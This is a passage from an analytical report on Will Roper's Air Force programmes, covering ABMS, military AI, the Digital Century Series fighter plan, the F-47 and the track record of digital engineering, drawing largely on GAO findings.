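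In September 2020, the Air Force held its most ambitious ABMS exercise. By Roper's account, five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, shared one picture of the battle, and data passed from machine to machine across more than 40 aircraft and other systems. AI tools proposed responses in seconds, a process he said normally took tens of minutes. At the end of the exercise, unusual weapons, including a guided projectile fired from a howitzer, shot down a target standing in for a cruise missile. The exercise was good evidence that the connections could work, but weaker evidence that they would survive a determined enemy's attempts to cut them.

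Roper used the exercise to answer GAO. He told the Defense Writers Group that he "absolutely" agreed with its criticisms, but that nobody could have written the missing documents earlier, because the military lacked the cloud computing and data services that everything else depended on. He said the programme had spent its first year building these through 38 projects, and that ABMS could now become a normal programme with a budget and a delivery date. He doubted that it could have survived another year of criticism. His argument is a reasonable defence of experimenting first, but Congress had just cut the programme's funding by 47 per cent, according to a budget analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

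The first product was to be a data relay on KC-46 tankers. The tankers refuel fighters outside the most dangerous airspace, so they could also pass information between the fighters and the cloud. Roper wanted the relay on every KC-46, and the plan in January 2021 was to field a first version that year.

That did not happen. By June 2021 the goal was to equip the first tanker by September 2022. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) reported that the Air Force planned prototypes on two tankers in fiscal 2024 and had dropped the link to the F-22. Wolfe's *USAF Moving to Field KC-46A Communications “Backbone”* (2023) reported that in August 2023 the general in charge narrowed the release again, to basic communications equipment on pallets that crews could start experimenting with. This equipment was still up to a year away.

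GAO also found in January 2023 that ABMS had delivered no capabilities. Roper had said in 2020 that air defence units watching the eastern and western United States were already using some of its software. Both statements could be true if GAO counted only finished releases, but either way the network was well behind his schedule.

The Air Force kept spending on ABMS. It moved the program to a new office in 2022 and requested more than $1 billion for it in fiscal 2026, nearly twice the previous year's request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Big IT Programs Need ‘Course Correction,’ General Says*. GAO has since closed all four of its 2020 recommendations as implemented. On affordability, the Air Force said it would fund only what fit into each year's budget. That limits annual spending but doesn't establish what the whole network will cost or when it will be finished.

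The original ambition has shrunk too. ABMS is the Air Force's part of a Pentagon-wide effort that began with the slogan "every sensor-to-every shooter". In GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a senior Air Force official calls that idea largely unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress. It also found that excessive classification was seriously hindering data sharing. This obstructs the second step of Roper's loop, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution.

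### Military AI in use, and AI against AI

American forces use AI and automated data tools in real operations, and some of the reported gains are large. Central Command told GAO that the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours had risen tenfold after it adopted tools from a series of Pentagon experiments. That figure reflects data-sharing as well as AI, and it doesn't measure how many of the targets were correctly identified. In another experiment, engineers joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether supplies would support a proposed operation. Planners had previously pieced this together from documents and slides.

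None of this is algorithmic warfare in Roper's sense. In a clear case, one side would interfere with the other's AI, the other would retrain it in response, and the first would then change its methods again. There appears to be little public evidence of such an exchange in combat. That may be partly because armies have little reason to announce that an enemy's deception worked or that they have found a way around it.

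The war in Ukraine comes closest to this forecast, because both sides quickly change their equipment in response to each other. Roper, who had visited Ukraine several times, told CSIS in November 2024 that the Ukrainians' cycle of adaptation took "a couple of weeks". He did not say how much of the change involved AI, and engineers can counter a new kind of jamming without it, by changing a radio or rewriting ordinary code.

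Some American units can also update software quickly. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that it had developed 62 software updates in ten months on a recent deployment, or about one every five days. That seems faster than Ukraine's pace, but the updates were to software for finding and processing targets, which is much easier to change than software that must pass a safety review before it can fly. The Air Force's separate contracts for the drones' autonomy software should make it easier to replace, but they don't by themselves shorten the testing.

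Work on protecting AI from deception is older than Roper's forecast. DARPA started a research programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception in 2019, and by 2025 it had another, SABER, to build a team that attacks the military's own AI to find its weaknesses. Roper said in June 2020 that the Air Force was doing basic research on hardened AI. That December he was considering letting hackers at the DEF CON conference try to beat ARTUµ, because companies put far more money into making AI than into learning how to break it. These efforts show that officials take the threat seriously, but not whether the AI now going into aircraft could withstand a capable enemy. The results that would settle that question are likely to be secret.

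In his 2024 interview, Roper still described algorithmic warfare as something to come. He expected each side to jam and deceive the other's AI, learn what the other was doing and retrain, perhaps minute by minute in the far future. He said the American system was "completely not ready" for this. He wanted the Pentagon to be able to produce new software in a day, and he questioned whether it could even attempt to do so in a couple of weeks, as Ukraine does. His remedy was to connect every aircraft to a detailed computer model that changes along with it, which is close to what his company sells. His diagnosis deserves more weight than his remedy, since GAO independently found some of the same obstacles to sharing data.

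## The Digital Century Series: a new fighter every few years

In 2019 Roper proposed that the Air Force go back to buying fighters as it had in the 1950s, in quick succession and without expecting every design to succeed. The fighters of that period, the Century Series, were named for their numbers, which started at F-100. CSIS's *The Air Force Digital Century Series*, a brief by Morgan Dwyer, counts at least ten designs, including the first supersonic fighter. Some prototypes flew within five years of starting development, and industry built more than 5,000 aircraft in a decade. But at least four designs never entered production, and several others suffered heavy losses in accidents and combat.

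By 2019 the gap between major programmes had grown to about 20 years, Roper told Tirpak (2019) in *Q&A*, and only two or three companies could still build a fighter. He feared that buying NGAD as the Pentagon had bought the F-35 would drive more of them out, perhaps leaving a single national fighter company. His alternative was a repeating cycle:

1. Several companies design aircraft at the same time, and the Air Force pays them enough to make a profit on design alone.
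2. The winner gets an order for 50 aircraft. The Air Force can then order 25 more, and another 25 after that.
3. In about the fourth year the Air Force opens a competition for the next design, or sooner if the first 50 disappoint. The losers keep some research money so that they can compete again.
4. Each type retires as the next one arrives, before it needs deep overhauls.

Roper thought 50 to 60 aircraft was the fewest a company could build profitably. Commanders had told him that anything smaller than a wing, about 72 aircraft, was harder to use.

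The plan depended on three methods. In agile software development, small teams release frequent updates instead of one finished package. An open architecture connects the parts of an aircraft in standard ways, so that one company's radar can replace another's. Digital engineering was the newest of the three, and Roper wanted its computer models to cover the factory as well as the aircraft, down to each worker's task and tools. Builders normally get faster with each aircraft they assemble. Roper wanted them to learn in the model instead, so that the first aircraft would go together as smoothly as the hundredth. If assembly also required less special tooling and fewer highly skilled workers, a small team could afford to build slowly.

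The Digital Century Series was more a plan that Roper was carrying out than a forecast. The Air Force opened an office at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio on 2 October 2019 to run it. By December 2020 the planned pace had slowed, and Roper told the Defense Writers Group that competitions would come six to eight years apart.

### Paying for new aircraft out of upkeep

Designing more aircraft costs more, and Roper did not expect extra money from Congress. He planned to cover the cost by spending less on aircraft after buying them. He said modernization and sustainment (maintenance, parts and repairs) took up 70 per cent of what the Air Force spent on its systems, so it could pay more for each aircraft and still save money overall if it stopped overhauling and upgrading old ones.

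An example shows how large the saving has to be. Suppose a fleet of one type, kept for 30 years, costs 100 units in total, split according to Roper's 70 per cent. The alternative is two successive types, each kept for 15 years.

| Plan | Cost to buy | Upkeep and upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| One type for 30 years | 30 | 70 |
| Two types for 15 years each | 60 | Must be below 40 to save money |
| Two types, each 10 per cent dearer to buy | 66 | Must be below 34 to save money |

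Upkeep has to fall by about 43 per cent in the second row and by more than 51 per cent in the third. Some of that is plausible, because an aircraft kept for only 15 years can avoid a mid-life upgrade and the worst problems of old age. But it still needs mechanics and spare parts every year, so most of the saving would have to come from modernization and major overhauls.

Roper said in December 2020 that his team had finished its first analysis and that the business case "does close". He gave reporters no figures. He added that this depended on the Pentagon judging aircraft by their total cost of ownership, which he said it did not do.

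Dwyer had already pointed out that small fleets cost more per aircraft to run than large ones, partly because types with little in common cannot share parts, training and test equipment. She was not convinced that the savings would cover the extra cost of design and production. She also thought the plan depended on keeping to the schedule. A company has little reason to give up decades of profitable repair work unless it believes another competition is only a few years away, and one round of budget cuts could destroy that belief.

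Pryce writes in *21st Century Boyd’s* that the original Century Series fighters were supposed to be replaced before maintenance became a burden, but development ran late and over budget, so the Air Force had to keep its flawed fighters longer than planned. The same delay would invalidate Roper's cost calculations. If a 15-year aircraft has to serve for 25, the Air Force pays for both frequent new designs and the overhauls those designs were meant to avoid. Pryce also doubted that computers would prevent such delays, since the F-35's designers had used digital tools too.

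### One winner for the F-47

NGAD was to be the first big test. In September 2020 Roper announced that a full-scale demonstrator had already flown, and in December he said it proved digital engineering could work on more than a training aircraft. He also said the Air Force now had a complete strategy for buying two or more competing designs in small lots.

The Air Force abandoned the strategy after the change of administration. In June 2022 Kendall, the new Air Force Secretary, said that developing NGAD would be long and complex and that Roper's ideas were interesting but did not suit everything, according to Meta-Defense's *The US Air Force definitively abandons the innovative ideas of Will Roper*. In March 2025 President Trump announced that Boeing would develop the fighter as the F-47.

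The F-47 is a conventional purchase in most of the ways that mattered to Roper. The Air Force plans to buy at least 185, about as many as the F-22s they will replace, whereas Roper's contract would have stopped at 100. Stassis (2026) reports in *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight* that the development contract also includes priced options for the first production aircraft. The Air Force does not appear to have scheduled a competition for a successor. The programme received $3.45 billion for fiscal 2026, and the request for fiscal 2027 is more than $5 billion.

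The F-47's first flight is due in 2028, and *美国空军：六代机F-47首飞目标仍锁定2028年* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the early 2030s for its entry into service. The first flight would come eight years after the announcement of the demonstrator. Under the 2019 plan, the Air Force would by then have been moving on to the F-47's successor.

Boeing also won the contract for the Navy's new carrier-based fighter on 29 September 2026, according to the same site. Boeing now has the contracts for both new crewed fighters, but Lockheed Martin still builds the F-35, so the industry has not shrunk to the single fighter company that Roper feared. Two weeks before the award, General Dale White, who oversees the F-47, said that developing both new fighters at once was a concern for industry (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Industrial Base Concerns Over Building F/A-XX And F-47 Remain*).

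The Air Force still uses digital engineering, although the Digital Century Series buying plan has ended. Trevithick (2026) reports in *How The Groundwork For F-47 Flight Testing Is Being Laid* that the service will test the F-47 with a changing mix of real flights and digital work.

The drones are closer to Roper's plan. The Air Force is buying CCA designs from two companies in successive batches, and it is buying the software separately. This keeps more than one company in business and makes parts of the system replaceable, as he wanted. Roper told CSIS that he had expected to buy such drones much as the Air Force buys weapons, from a production line that keeps running as the drones are used up in combat.

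The Air Force has not yet held regular competitions for new airframes or retired old ones early instead of upgrading them, both of which the idea requires. Production has only just been approved, so neither could have happened yet. The cost argument may also be weaker for drones. Roper himself noted that there is no 70 per cent to save on satellites, because nobody brings them back for repair. There might not be much to save on a drone that spends most of peacetime in storage either.

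### The e-series programmes

In January 2021, just before leaving office, Roper published 14 principles for digital engineering. A programme that met them could put an "e" before its name. It mainly needed authoritative models, meaning that officials would accept the models' results in place of some physical work, such as building a prototype or running a test. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force acquisition executive unveils next e-Plane, publishes digital engineering guidebook* names five programmes that had qualified: NGAD, the T-7A trainer, new engines for the B-52 bomber, new wings for the A-10 attack aircraft, and the Ground-Based Strategic Deterrent, a nuclear missile now called Sentinel. Roper wrote that the last three had achieved "paradigm-shifting performance".

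Three of the five have since had serious delays or cost increases.

| Programme | Original date for first use | Latest date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-7A | 2024 | As soon as 2027 | Boeing had lost over $1.1 billion by August 2023 |
| B-52 engines | About 2028 | 2033 | Over $15.4 billion, up 38 per cent since 2018 |
| Sentinel | 2029 | Under revision | $140.9 billion in a 2024 estimate, up 81 per cent |

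The T-7A was Roper's best example. Boeing designed and built the first aircraft in 36 months. According to TWZ's *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering Revolution*, Boeing told GAO that its digital methods had cut assembly hours for the test aircraft by 80 per cent and raised production quality by 50 per cent. These figures are Boeing's own and cover only assembly.

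The T-7A ran into trouble later. In 2023 GAO reported continuing problems with the escape system, including the ejection seats, along with immature flight-control software and late simulators. The Air Force had hoped to approve production in 2022. Ryan (2026) reported in *T-7A Completes First Joint Test Sortie* that the first flight to combine developmental testers with operational testers, who represent future users, took place on 25 June 2026. The trainer could formally enter service in 2027, Seck (2026) reported in *Too easy to fly?*, but it will not start to replace the old T-38s at Sheppard Air Force Base in Texas until 2034.

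The B-52 programme is the clearest evidence of what the models could and could not do. In June 2023, wind-tunnel tests showed that air entered the new engines unevenly, which could make the fan stall in flight. Roper had described the engine pods as fully digital, but only a physical test revealed the fault. The models then helped engineers redesign the inlet, and further tests verified the new version in June 2025. Officials told GAO that digital tools had also made it easier for the Air Force and its contractors to work together (*B-52 Bomber*, 2026).

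The engines still fell behind schedule. Full flight testing will start about four years late, at the beginning of fiscal 2029, the same quarter in which the Air Force plans to start production. GAO warned that any fault found in flight could then mean rebuilding engines and aircraft. The programme does not plan to build a digital twin, a model that updates itself with data from the real aircraft, although such twins were central to Roper's idea.

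Sentinel's cost rose so far that the law required a Pentagon review in 2024. The Pentagon traced most of the increase to the launch sites rather than the missile, so the increase is weak evidence against the missile's digital design. The Air Force is still restructuring the programme, and GAO continues to find cost, schedule and design problems, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: Nuclear Modernization Programs Show Mixed Progress*.

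The A-10 is harder to judge because GAO's latest annual review does not assess the new wings separately. Roper said the government had lost track of the aircraft's definitive design as work passed from one contractor to another, and had recreated much of it digitally. The government needed the digital wing design to hold a competition to build the wing. That was a practical gain, but the aircraft may not fly long enough to get the full benefit, since the Air Force's fiscal 2027 budget would retire half of the A-10 fleet.

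### Kendall's 20 per cent and Roper's reply

Kendall said in 2023 that digital engineering had been "over-hyped". He had tried to get good data on the savings, and his best guess was around 20 per cent in cost and time. He expected smaller savings on aircraft that differed greatly from earlier ones, because engineers have less reason to trust their models of such aircraft. He also suspected that engineers would use the time saved to keep refining a design instead of finishing it.

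A 20 per cent saving would be valuable, but it would not by itself make the Digital Century Series cheaper than keeping a single type for 30 years. In the illustrative example, it would cut the purchase price of each type from 30 to 24, so the single type would cost 94 in all. Two types would cost 48 to buy, so their upkeep would have to fall by more than 34 per cent, to below 46, for them to cost less.

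Roper blamed the T-7A's troubles on its fixed-price contract, under which Boeing has to absorb extra costs. He told Breaking Defense in August 2023 that the aircraft was "a wonderful achievement in our first lesson on digital engineering", and that nobody since 1958 had built and flown an aircraft in three years. He was in charge when the Air Force awarded the contract in 2018, but others had drawn up its terms before he arrived.

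His explanation is incomplete. A fixed price explains why Boeing lost money, and it may have made the company slower to pay for fixes, but it does not explain why the escape system and the software needed fixing. An Air Force spokesperson attributed some of the delay to Boeing's inability to correct faults quickly, though digital engineering is supposed to make such corrections easier. Roper's three-year record also covers only the first aircraft. By May 2023 Boeing had still not flown a T-7A built to the production standard. NGAD similarly had an early demonstrator followed by a long wait for the fighter. Digital methods seem to have helped much more with getting a first aircraft into the air than with the testing and correction that follow.

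Roper conceded some of this, telling TWZ that "digital engineering isn't magic" and that its users would have to decide whether they trusted the models behind its predictions.

### Secrecy, ownership and paper

By November 2024 Roper had a broader explanation, that the Pentagon had never been able to use the method properly. He held up Formula One as the example to follow. Teams there build more than 1,000 digital versions of a car for each race, wait until the last moment to choose one, and feed data from the real car back into the models. He told CSIS that a racing team can do this because it owns nearly all its data, keeps it on one network and certifies many things itself.

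A military aircraft has none of these advantages. The main contractor and its suppliers guard their designs from one another. Secrecy rules keep data separated by classification level. The government has to certify the aircraft but does not build it, so engineers send copies of their work back and forth and officials read documents before signing them. Roper said that some secret programmes had gone a decade without adding new technology for fear of losing their certification.

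GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) supports Roper's claim that the method has been little used. Few of the programmes it reviewed had a digital twin that met GAO's standards or a digital thread, which is a shared record linking a system's design, test and repair data. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. GAO also agrees with Roper that the tools are worth having. It found that a digital twin of the B-52's new radar cover might have exposed design faults earlier, but the officials in charge of the radar said a twin would be too difficult and costly for hardware designed 20 years ago.

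This is a better defence of digital engineering than of the Digital Century Series. Dwyer listed data ownership among the obstacles to the plan in 2019, and secrecy and government certification were not new problems either. Roper's schedule would work only if the Air Force overcame all three within a few years.

His company, Istari, is trying to replace paper certification. In November 2024 he said that it was working with the Air Force and Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, to pass an airworthiness assessment digitally. Normally an official reads a document about part of an aircraft and decides whether that part meets the rules. Roper wants to turn each rule into an automated test, so that designers can check each change in moments. This would make small changes much easier to approve. But the tests run on a digital model of the aircraft and are only as reliable as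 that model, so somebody still has to fly a new kind of aircraft to find out whether its model is right.
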